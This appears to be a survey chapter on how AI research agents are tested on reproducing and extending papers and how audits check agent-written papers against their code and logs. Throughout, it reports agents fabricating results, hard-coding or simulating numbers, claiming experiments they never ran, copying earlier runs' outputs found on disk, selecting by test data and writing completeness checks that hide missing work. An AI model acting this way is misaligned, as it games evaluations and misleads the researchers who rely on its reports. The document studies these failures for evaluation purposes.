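Some tests use ordinary research tasks instead of planted temptations. Researchers give an agent a published paper and ask it to repeat the main experiment, or to improve on the paper's method using the same data and scoring. The paper describes the original data, baselines, training procedure and scores, so a checker can compare the agent's experiment with the original piece by piece. This can reveal a missing component or a baseline that the agent never ran. Such gaps are harder to notice in new research, because nobody has written down what the experiment should contain.

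### A contract for each experiment

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined 30 long runs, each reproducing a different well-known method, across 12 fields of machine learning. Their system, ABE-Ralph, takes a Claude model step by step from finding the data to writing the report.

Each run follows a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, the required datasets and components, the baselines, the metrics and the computing budget. Yu and colleagues print the contract for Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a method that finds the passages most likely to answer a question. It requires two question-answering datasets and a comparison with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The target for DPR's recall, a measure of how often the right passage is among the top 20 results, is 0.78, and any score from 0.73 to 0.80 is acceptable. The reproduction fails if BM25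 matches or beats DPR. The contract allows smaller batches and less training because the agent has at most 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor.

The numerical check has two conditions. The difference between the new method's score and the baseline's must have the same sign in the agent's run as in the paper, so a method that beat the baseline in the paper must beat it again. The new method's score must also be within a set tolerance (5% in the DPR contract) of the score in the paper. If a paper reports 78 for its method and 60 for the baseline, a run that gets 75 and 62 passes. A run that gets 77 and 79 fails because the baseline scored higher, and one that gets 65 and 50 fails because 65 is 17% below 78.

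Neither condition depends on how the agent got its numbers, so a program that looks up stored answers could pass. A single run in which the method wins by a tenth of a point could also pass, though that margin may be chance. ABE-Ralph therefore also searches the code for the required components and has a language model review whether the experiment supports the claims.

The pseudocode in the appendix describes weaker checks than the main text. In the pseudocode, the numerical step confirms that the results file has entries for the expected datasets and method but doesn't compare any values, and the reviewing model reads the paper's claims and the agent's own report. If the software works this way, the reviewer could miss a change that the agent didn't disclose, and the number of runs that passed may be too high.

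### Five kinds of failure

Thirteen of the 30 runs passed every check. Yu and colleagues found 33 faults in the other 17 and sorted them into five types:

| Type of failure | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | A run on DDIM, a faster way to generate images, never ran the slower method it was meant to beat |
| Procedure changed without notice | 6 | A run on the summarising model PEGASUS trained a new model on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the published pretrained one |
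| Test too small for the method's advantage to appear | 4 | An image-recognition transformer, trained on a small dataset, lost to older kinds of network |
| Results saved under the wrong name | 2 | A results file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | A run on the object detector YOLO had no results for one of the main test datasets |

A wrong label in a results file doesn't make the science wrong, and an unfinished experiment can be reported honestly. Excluding these two types of fault, 12 of the 30 runs had at least one of the other three.

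The paper's most striking example concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents it has searched for. According to the main text, the answer generator failed to compile, and the agent replaced this learned component with a function that looked up exactly matching strings, which reached the expected scores without any training. The appendix instead says that the generator answered from memory whenever the search failed, and got 1.8% of those answers right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. Because the two accounts differ, the lookup is better treated as an illustration of this type of failure than as a well-documented case.

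The attempt to repeat an experiment on PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, is easier to interpret. The experiment called for simulated robots, whose joints move by continuous amounts, and all nine of those runs crashed. The report still claimed success on continuous control, which is fabrication in the sense used here, because its only evidence came from CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task in which the only moves are left and right.

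### What a 93% execution rate leaves out

Yu and colleagues report an execution rate of 93% for ABE-Ralph, or 28 of the 30 runs. Since 16 runs were incomplete, at least 14 of them must have counted as executed despite missing datasets, baselines or settings. A program that finishes without crashing was installed correctly and given valid commands, but it may still have trained the wrong model, used the wrong data or skipped the comparison the paper was about.

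A program can report success even when it has failed. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a trial phase in which a simulation exited normally after a fatal input error. A setup tool would also have supplied the wrong database while reporting it as verified. The team then made it a rule to judge success by the files a run produced.

A clear specification is of limited help. Yu and colleagues also gave Claude Code the contract's requirements, and it scored 51.0 out of 100, against 58.8 for ABE-Ralph. According to its logs, Claude Code often shrank images or bypassed parts of a network to get the code to run.

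They also removed the instructions for each of ABE-Ralph's checks, one at a time. The average score fell by 0.7 points without the instructions for the numerical check, 1.6 without those for the code check and 5.5 without those for the review of the claims. This fits their view that an agent can easily reach plausible numbers by a shortcut. But the score also rewards a tidy code folder and code that runs without crashing, so it only partly measures whether the experiment was faithful.

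### When a smaller experiment is fair

Researchers routinely scale experiments down. Few have the resources to repeat a training run that occupied a large company's computers for weeks, and a small version is often a sensible first test. Counting every reduction as a fault would be unfair, and the DPR contract does not do so.

Some benchmarks build smaller experiments into the task. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers before any agent started, picking the configuration that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's central claim. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce a figure. They prompted agents to run the most faithful smaller version when the full experiment would not fit, and rewarded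 this in the grading. They trained an agent, Faraday, on 242 such tasks. On 68 others, a language-model judge scored it 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5, so agents can probably learn to do such replications better.

A reduction becomes a fault when the report doesn't mention it, or when the conclusion goes further than the smaller test allows. The image-recognition transformer lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy because the agent skipped its pretraining. The agent could correctly report that older networks beat a transformer on a small dataset without pretraining. That result wouldn't contradict the original paper, whose claim assumes pretraining on a very large dataset.

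Shrinking the test set can reverse a result by chance. Suppose one method is right 82% of the time and another 80%. On 200 test questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated. The worse method would score higher in roughly three tests out of ten. An agent that used 200 questions instead of 10,000 could therefore fail to reproduce a real gain even if its code were correct. A reader who knew the number of questions could allow for that.

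Disclosure also has to cover changes made after someone has approved the plan. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that a person may approve one plan, but a later configuration edit can make the software run another. A report that cites the approved plan would then mislead the reader, though a claim ledger linking each number to its run could expose the change. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens.

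Yu and colleagues attribute many of their unfinished runs to memory and time limits. A shortage of computing power explains little about the failures in RECLAIM, where Salunkhe and colleagues set each budget to suit the chosen experiment. Runs that failed to reproduce the result used only 29% of their budget on average.

### Extending a paper, and files left by earlier runs

Another kind of benchmark keeps a paper's data, scoring code and baselines but withholds its new method. The agent has to devise its own method and beat the baselines. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) did this with five papers from leading 2025 conferences. Its main agent, powered by GPT-5, attempted each paper three times and beat the baselines in 1 of the 15 attempts. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

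The one success involved explaining a model's predictions on time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, well above the withheld published method's 0.463, but it scored 0.525 on the other, below the supplied baseline's 0.573.

Scores close to the published result could also be failures. One task was to teach an image classifier new categories while keeping its ability to recognize the old ones. The agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, or 91% of the published method's 88.0%, but the baseline it was given reached 86.8%.

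In another run, the agent received a hint about the published method, which generates artificial experience for training. The agent wrote a generator, but it never produced any data, and training continued without it. The run scored 71, compared with about 4,100 for the published method. Because the agent trained without any artificial experience, the score is not evidence about whether the idea works.

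Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code, running Opus 4.5. In an early trial on the time-series task, it could not generate some synthetic data it needed. It searched the disk, found folders left by five earlier runs, and copied about 6 MB of precomputed results into its own workspace.

Garikaparthi and colleagues call this cheating, and it is also a case of warm state. Any score would have depended partly on other agents' work and on which runs came first. Re-executing the code in the same workspace would have given the same score, but running it on a clean machine would have revealed the missing step. The researchers isolated the workspaces before their final runs, so the reported results don't include this case.

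A stricter remedy is to regenerate all the results after the agent has finished. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) delete the agent's outputs, restore only the code package it submitted, and run that package in a fresh container with no network access. They grade only the files this run produces.

A clean rerun would not have caught the problem with another of Claude Code's results in ResearchGym. On a task that matches images with text, the agent tried two configurations. One found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time. The other found the right image 79.26% of the time but the right text only 0.1% of the time. The agent reported the two high scores as results of a single method. Both scores were real, but neither configuration had achieved both, and Garikaparthi and colleagues threw the results out.

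Newer agents may extend published work more reliably. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 tasks of improving a published baseline, for 324 runs in total. The harness kept the test data hidden, chose the version with the best validation score and ran the final test itself. This prevents agents from choosing a version by its test score, which Luo and colleagues found The AI Scientist v2 doing. With that safeguard, The AI Scientist v2 came first, with an average improvement equal to 19% of the metric's full range. But the average counts any result below the baseline as zero, so it doesn't show how often the agents did worse than the baseline.

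### Reproduction scores from 2025 to late 2026

In early 2025, agents rarely got a whole experiment right. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set agents 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers. For each task, agents received a research question, an outline of the method and code with the key parts removed. The best agent got the design, code and conclusion right, and produced code that ran, on 0.5% of the tasks checked. The most common fault was code that lacked an essential part of the method (39.7%), followed by wrongly configured software (29.4%). Some agents gave plausible answers without running the experiment.

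Those figures are now out of date, though progress depends on how much the agent has to build. Agents have become good at running code released with a paper, which is what CORE-Bench tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent scored above 21% on the benchmark's hardest tasks in 2024, but one using a late-2025 model reached 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. The tasks mostly involve rerunning existing code, so a success doesn't show that the original experiment was sound.

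RECLAIM, by Salunkhe and colleagues, tests whether agents can rerun a paper's experiments and whether they can rebuild missing parts. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers where the code, data and trained model had been released, 27% where it had to train the model itself, and 15% where it also had to write the code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

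The most common mistake in RECLAIM, made in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using much computing time.

PAPERBENCHX, from October 2026, tested stronger models on 93 tasks, mostly in physics, engineering, chemistry and biology. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 59.1% of the available credit, but passed 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. In March, the best system on the 30 physics tasks of *PRBench* (2026) had scored 34%, and no agent had reproduced a paper from start to finish. The two benchmarks use different tasks and grading, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress.

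Wu and colleagues also graded each stage of the work. GPT-6 Astra earned 72.7% for setting up the scientific model, 69.4% for running it and 52.8% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both setting up and running the model, but only 53 of these were full reproductions. Many of the others ran to the end but produced a result that differed from the paper's, or too little evidence for its claim.

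### Judging a result without a reference

When an agent's number differs from the published one, the problem may be in the paper. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody has repeated those experiments by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agents' errors from variation in seeds and hardware. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) examined 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature* and found that 11 omitted or confused necessary information, so a reader could repeat the analysis in more than one way. People also have trouble reproducing papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

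A known result can make an agent look better than it is. The 30 methods that Yu and colleagues chose are famous, and a language model has probably seen code for most of them in training. An agent that knows the expected number can also copy it. In nine of the RECLAIM runs, the agent's main failure was repeating a number from the authors' files.

*NatureBench* (2026) is closer to new research. It gives agents a scientific problem from a paper, and they can use any method to try to match or beat the published score. ABE-Ralph succeeded on 5 of the 23 tasks it tried. Because the agent chooses its own method, a checker can compare the scores but has no original procedure to compare the agent's code with.

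New research has no published score to compare against, and none of these benchmarks shows how an agent behaves without one. It would have to decide for itself whether an experiment had worked, and agents in RECLAIM did this poorly even when they had the paper's number. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the language model that audited their logs and outputs counted 73. The agent running MiniMax-M2.7 claimed too many, 43 against the auditor's 10, while the one running DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, 19 against the auditor's 27.

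## Papers written by agents, checked against their code and logs

Even when research is new and has no published score to match, a checker can compare the agent's paper with its code, logs and result files. This can establish whether the agent ran the experiment it describes and got the numbers it reports, but not whether the finding is true. The files are important for detecting faults, since Luo and colleagues found that a language model given only the paper did about as well as by guessing. Several groups have checked collections of agent-written papers against their files.

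### One claim at a time

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that treats each number in a paper as a separate claim. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, first lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, along with the label of each figure. It then reads the code and looks for contradictions, such as a paper that names one model while the code loads another. If reading doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts.

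A claim is "verified" if the code or a run supports it. The verdict is "no code files" if the agent found no relevant code, and "insufficient evidence" if it found some but not enough to decide. The other three verdicts are kinds of fabrication. In data fabrication, the code uses different input data from the paper. In experiment fabrication, the code follows a different procedure. In result fabrication, the logs or a new run give a different number. A claim with several of these faults gets the label that comes first in the order data, experiment, result.

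By these definitions, a wrong formula in the code is fabrication too.

One claim in the study is that the BiCA method has a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. According to the paper, this is the share of episodes that reach the task's goal within a step limit. The evaluation script generates the rate by adding normally distributed random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, instead of running episodes and counting successes. FabScore classified this as experiment fabrication.

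To find the fault in this number, someone has to read the script and compare it with the definition in the paper, because rerunning the script would not expose it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and the script averages ten draws, the average will fall within about 2.8 points of 85% in 95 runs out of 100. A second run would therefore roughly reproduce the first, and the log would match the paper. More repetitions would only narrow the interval around 85%.

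### Which papers had the most fabrication

Chen and colleagues used FabScore to check 6,978 claims in 144 papers with code. They classified 50.0% of the claims as verified, 21.2% as fabricated, and 28.8% as undetermined. Excluding the undetermined claims, about 30% were rated fabricated.

Ninety of the papers came from three automated research systems: the first version of The AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026), which the company Analemma runs. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, though people could help with them.

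| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

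FabScore could settle less than a third of the claims in the accepted conference papers, which is the main reason they look much better than the rejected ones. Of the claims it settled, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. The accepted papers had an even smaller share of verified claims than the rejected ones, so acceptance did not indicate that a reader could check the numbers.

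Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 1,174 were experiment fabrications. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort these by cause. In 44.6%, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment, as with the success rate. Another 24.0% came from a formula or metric that the agent implemented wrongly, and 18.8% from code whose order or logic differed from what the paper described. The researchers think the agents planned experiments too complex for them to build, then took shortcuts.

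Only 99 claims involved data fabrication, and in about two-thirds of those the agent had used made-up data in place of a real dataset. One conference paper claimed a 15–30% improvement in detecting anomalies on real data. Its repository contained no such experiment. It had a list of hard-coded scores and a code comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

Result fabrication was the easiest kind to check, because 85.9% of these 206 claims conflicted with a log or result file that the agent had saved. One FARS paper reported an effect of about 10 percentage points where the results file had 2.2, a mistake that a reader could have found without running any code.

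### Whether the verdicts are right

Six AI researchers checked the fabrications FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each case separately and then agreed on a verdict. With Claude Code as the checker, they confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. With OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because it produced fewer false positives.

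Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications a checker misses, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure this separately because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand takes too long. In their comparison, Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers, so Claude Code probably missed at least 128 of them, or nearly half. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, because each agent draws up its own list of claims. The overall figure of 21.2% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

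FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the Agents4Science submissions, but AI reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%). They caught data fabrication most often (51.9%) and experiment fabrication, which seldom leaves a trace in the text, least often (10.2%). Most of the successful reviews had noticed that two parts of the paper contradicted each other, and only 4.1% had noticed a conflict between the paper and its code.

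This comparison slightly favours FabScore because it counts only the problems FabScore found. Reviewers might have noticed problems that FabScore missed, and their job also includes judging whether the work is interesting.

### The same papers with and without their folders

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5) write research papers. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave an agent a field of computer science and short guidelines, and left it to choose an idea, run the experiments and write them up. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, for 117 papers in all.

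An automated reviewer from Stanford first scored the papers without their code or logs, on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.59 for 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 for 100 that it rejected. By this measure, Claude Code's papers were about as good as a typical human submission. But the measure is poor, because the automated reviewer's averages for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, while those of ICLR's human reviewers differed by 1.52.

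Next, all three agents reviewed every paper along with its code and logs. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper and its artifacts themselves.

| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with artifacts | Paper conflicts with artifacts | Papers with false references | Underpowered experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
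| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The reviewers changed along with the information, so the fall in scores doesn't measure the effect of the artifacts alone. The conflicts are firmer evidence because the researchers verified them by hand. A paper had a conflict if its numbers differed from the result files or logs, or if it described components or settings that the code didn't have. The researchers found conflicts in 2 of Codex's 39 papers, 12 of Claude Code's and 30 of Kimi Code's. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported scores for baselines it had never run.

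Codex's papers matched their logs partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and it often presented its work as a pilot study. The researchers called a paper underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset where readers would expect several, or a single random seed for a comparison that varies from run to run. By that standard, 41% of Codex's papers were underpowered and could support only weak conclusions, even though their numbers matched the logs.

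Agents also left out experiments they had planned. In 18% to 33% of papers, depending on the agent, the code lacked a baseline or other test named in the plan, or the work departed from the plan or the paper in a similar way. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they cited newer ones in the same paper. Checking a paper against its code and logs would not reveal that a baseline was outdated if the agent had run it as reported.

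When Zhang and colleagues repeated Codex's eight GPU fields on faster processors, its average score with artifacts fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a leading conference.

### Open problems chosen by scientists

In ResearchArena, an agent could pick a question small enough to answer. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned the problems instead. Their team, from Carnegie Mellon University, several US national laboratories and other institutions, recruited ten scientists who had written papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Each scientist proposed follow-up work that nobody had published and set the conditions a paper on it would have to meet, which produced 15 problems in total. About half have no single score to improve, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm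 can tolerate before its output fails.

Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers in total. Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, computing resources agreed with the scientists, and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the software restarted it up to five times so it could review its own work. The instructions stated all the conditions in advance, including the rule that every number must trace to a log.

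GPT-6 Astra, with access to the whole folder, then judged each paper by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the work was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. It graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

No paper passed on all three counts, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. The failures fall into these groups, and one paper can appear in several:

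| Integrity failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| Claims of completed work that the agent hadn't done | 68 |
| Held-out test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. The judge found no numbers in any of the 15 that contradicted the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and three open-weight models, passed on none. Only one of the 135 papers, written by Astra, was both honest and complete.

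Each paper had about 18 integrity questions, and a single "no" was enough to fail it. If an agent passed each question with the same probability, independently of the others, it would pass all 18 about two-thirds of the time at Astra's average of 97.8%, and about one time in six at Claude Opus 5.5's 90.4%. At 65%, close to the average for several of the others, it would almost never pass them all. So the gap between 11 papers and none exaggerates the difference between the agents. But when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the questions to be passed, the six weakest agents still had no passes, while Astra rose to 13 papers and the other two to nine each.

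To see how the failures arose, the researchers read the records of 64 runs. In 58, the agent accepted its own work on weak evidence. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script covered them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based the check on the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing, and the agent relied on this check in later reviews.

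In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. This is honest and would not fail the integrity check, but the scientist still does not get the result.

### Numbers from the wrong run

An integrity failure can be small. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, read the judge's reasons and found papers that claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs had 320, or ten random seeds where the agent had run nine. They also traced 211 reported results from 18 of the papers by hand and found that 53 had no proper support. For 47 of the 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims in those papers, they estimated that this was true of 81% of unsupported results.

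They conclude that most of these errors are misattributions, in which the agent attached a real number to the wrong result. Some of their examples fit this well. One paper reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but the file has that value for the baseline. Another reports a standard deviation as the error itself.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it seems, because these folders contain so many numbers that a wrong value can easily match one by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of real claims to make values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of those also matched something in the files. A number that an agent had invented would usually match something too. In one case, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The examples show that agents do misattribute numbers, but a match alone isn't enough to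 tell whether a number was misattributed or invented.

Claude Opus 5.5 also graded 30 of the papers for integrity, using the same questions. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents highest for integrity, followed by those by Anthropic's agents and then those by open-weight models, which makes it less likely that Astra was favouring its own developer. But the total of 114 failures depends on which model is judging, and no human reviewers have settled the disagreements.

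The evidence for the judge is better on whether a paper had met its scientific goal. The scientists read three anonymous papers on their own problem, and the judge's verdict agreed with all 41 of their criticisms on that point.

### Accurate reports of weak research

Matching the logs is a minimum standard for a paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, describes an experiment with more time and closer expert attention. As mentioned earlier, the study found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments, but its agents still produced papers that the experts rejected.

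The researchers took the central questions of two papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and credit for GPUs. The results were then reviewed by the people who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions.

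The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small datasets that were synthetic or picked by hand, and when an idea failed there, they presented the failure as a substantive finding. Even if such a failure is reported accurately, it is no reason to abandon the idea, because the test was too small to detect a real effect. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

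Both agents had the time and money to do more. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers, which the agents consulted dozens of times, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways. But two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and as much of the other material as they could, so that other experts can judge.

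### Why the rates differ so much

The shares in these studies range from 0.4% to 84%, partly because the studies count different things. FabScore's 0.4% for FARS is the share of claims that are fabricated, while 10% of the same papers contain at least one fabrication. Longer papers have more chances to contain an error. If each of 50 numbers in a paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 39% of such papers will contain at least one wrong number. *Into the Unknown* counts whole papers, and also fails them for faults such as using the test data too early, which FabScore doesn't look for as a separate category.

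Task difficulty also matters. GPT-5.4 had conflicts in 5% of its papers in ResearchArena, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from the same company, failed the integrity check on 60% of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. GPT-5.4 chose its own questions and kept them small, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to carry out a scientist's plan with a long list of required experiments and records, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is less honest. An agent that can't finish such a plan has to admit it, change the plan or claim work it hasn't done, and each extra requirement gives it another chance to describe its work incorrectly.

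Agents may fabricate less when they start from a template. The AI Scientist's rate of fabricated claims was about a quarter of MLR-Agent's, even though it ran on older models, from 2024. The AI Scientist edits an existing program that already loads a real dataset and computes the score, while MLR-Agent starts from an empty folder. FabScore found no data fabrication in The AI Scientist's papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the template explains the difference, but they didn't run one system with and without a template, and the two systems also worked on different topics.

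Comparisons within one study are the best evidence about the models themselves, since the tasks and the judge stay the same. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 had no passes and Claude Opus 5.5 had four, while GPT-5.6 Sol had six and GPT-6 Astra had 11. This points to real progress in a short time. Longer runs do not explain the improvement, since Astra's runs took a median of 1.3 hours and DeepSeek's took 19.5. However, different companies' models ran in different agent software, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that one automatic completeness check crashed much more often for some of the Claude agents. Some of the difference between companies may therefore come from the software.

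### Human papers run again

Papers written by people also contain numbers that don't match their code. The closest thing to a comparison comes from two projects in the summer of 2026 that used agents to re-run experiments from papers at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

The Chinese news article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (Cheng, 2026) describes an American company's audit of all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks. Of these, 92 had at least five claims that an agent could test. The agent reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of the 92 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. Some of the failures look like the mismatches in agents' papers. One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model the figure was 6.31%. Another paper contained a table that no script in its code could produce.

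The second project was a public event organised by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. It also found that 23% of all the papers had at least one claim that the reproduction attempts had contradicted or disputed.

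That 23% and the 70% of Agents4Science submissions with a fabrication measure different things. FabScore checks for conflicts between a paper and its own code, while the ICML projects tried to reproduce the result, which can fail even if the paper is accurate. Missing files and broken software libraries stopped some of the company's runs, and four papers depended on models that had since been withdrawn. Hugging Face notes in its guide for the agents in the public event that many AI papers come without code.

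The agents doing the checking also make mistakes. The agents in RECLAIM failed on most papers even with the code, data and trained model, so a low success rate at ICML may partly reflect the agents' limits. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered participants $20 of GPU credit, too little to repeat most large training runs. One entry, Ighomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a claim on five maths problems instead of the paper's own benchmark, and labelled the attempt "toy-scale". Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

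The groups of papers also differ. ICML's reviewers had already selected the human papers, and the company examined only the ones chosen for talks, while ResearchArena and *Into the Unknown* kept everything their agents produced. Agents' folders also contain logs and failed runs, which people seldom publish, so a checker has more chances to find a conflict with the paper. By 2026, agents had presumably written some of the code behind the human papers too.

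A fairer test would ask the same questions of human papers, with their complete working folders, and would probably find some mismatches. One sentence in *Into the Unknown* names GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check, although the paper's results list three such agents. Other passages refer to 105 submissions instead of 135, so the sentence is probably left over from a draft that covered seven agents.

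## How well automated checkers catch bad results

Between January and April 2026, a University of Zurich project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Nobody knew how good the papers were, because having experts read them all would have cost too much. Anyone who runs agents at that pace will probably also use AI to check the papers, and will then need to know how good the checker is.

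AI checkers can also create more work than people can handle. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied an automated workflow to the data and code released with 4,452 articles in five economics journals. The workflow repeated the original calculations and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Someone still has to find out which of these flags matter.

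### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of errors that a checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are actual errors. A checker that flags every number has perfect recall, but its flags don't help separate wrong numbers from correct ones.

Suppose a batch of agent-written papers contains 1,000 numbers, of which 20 are wrong. A checker finds 19 of the 20, so its recall is 95%. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct numbers, which adds 98 more alarms. Only 19 of the 117 alarms are right, a precision of 16%. If a person needs 15 minutes to look into each one, the job takes about 29 hours, and more than 24 of them go on numbers that were fine. The same checker does much better on a batch with more errors:

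| | 20 of 1,000 numbers wrong | 300 of 1,000 numbers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (95%) | 19 | 285 |
| False alarms (10% of correct numbers) | 98 | 70 |
| Precision | 16% | 80% |

Even in the first batch, the checker saves work, since the person checks 117 numbers instead of 1,000 and only one error remains in the rest. But as agents make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the checkers improve too.

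Precision is easier to measure than recall, because people only have to check the alarms. To measure recall, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. FabScore's alarms were nearly all correct, but it probably missed almost half the fabrications.

### Known errors in policy papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built such a test in *Verifying the Verifiers* for the kind of paper their APE project produces. They first wrote CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors a policy evaluation can contain. Each paper in the main test has one known error, and a checker's score is the share of those errors it finds. By September 2026 they had tested 80 configurations.

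By February 2026 the best models found about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. The lowest price for finding half the errors also fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

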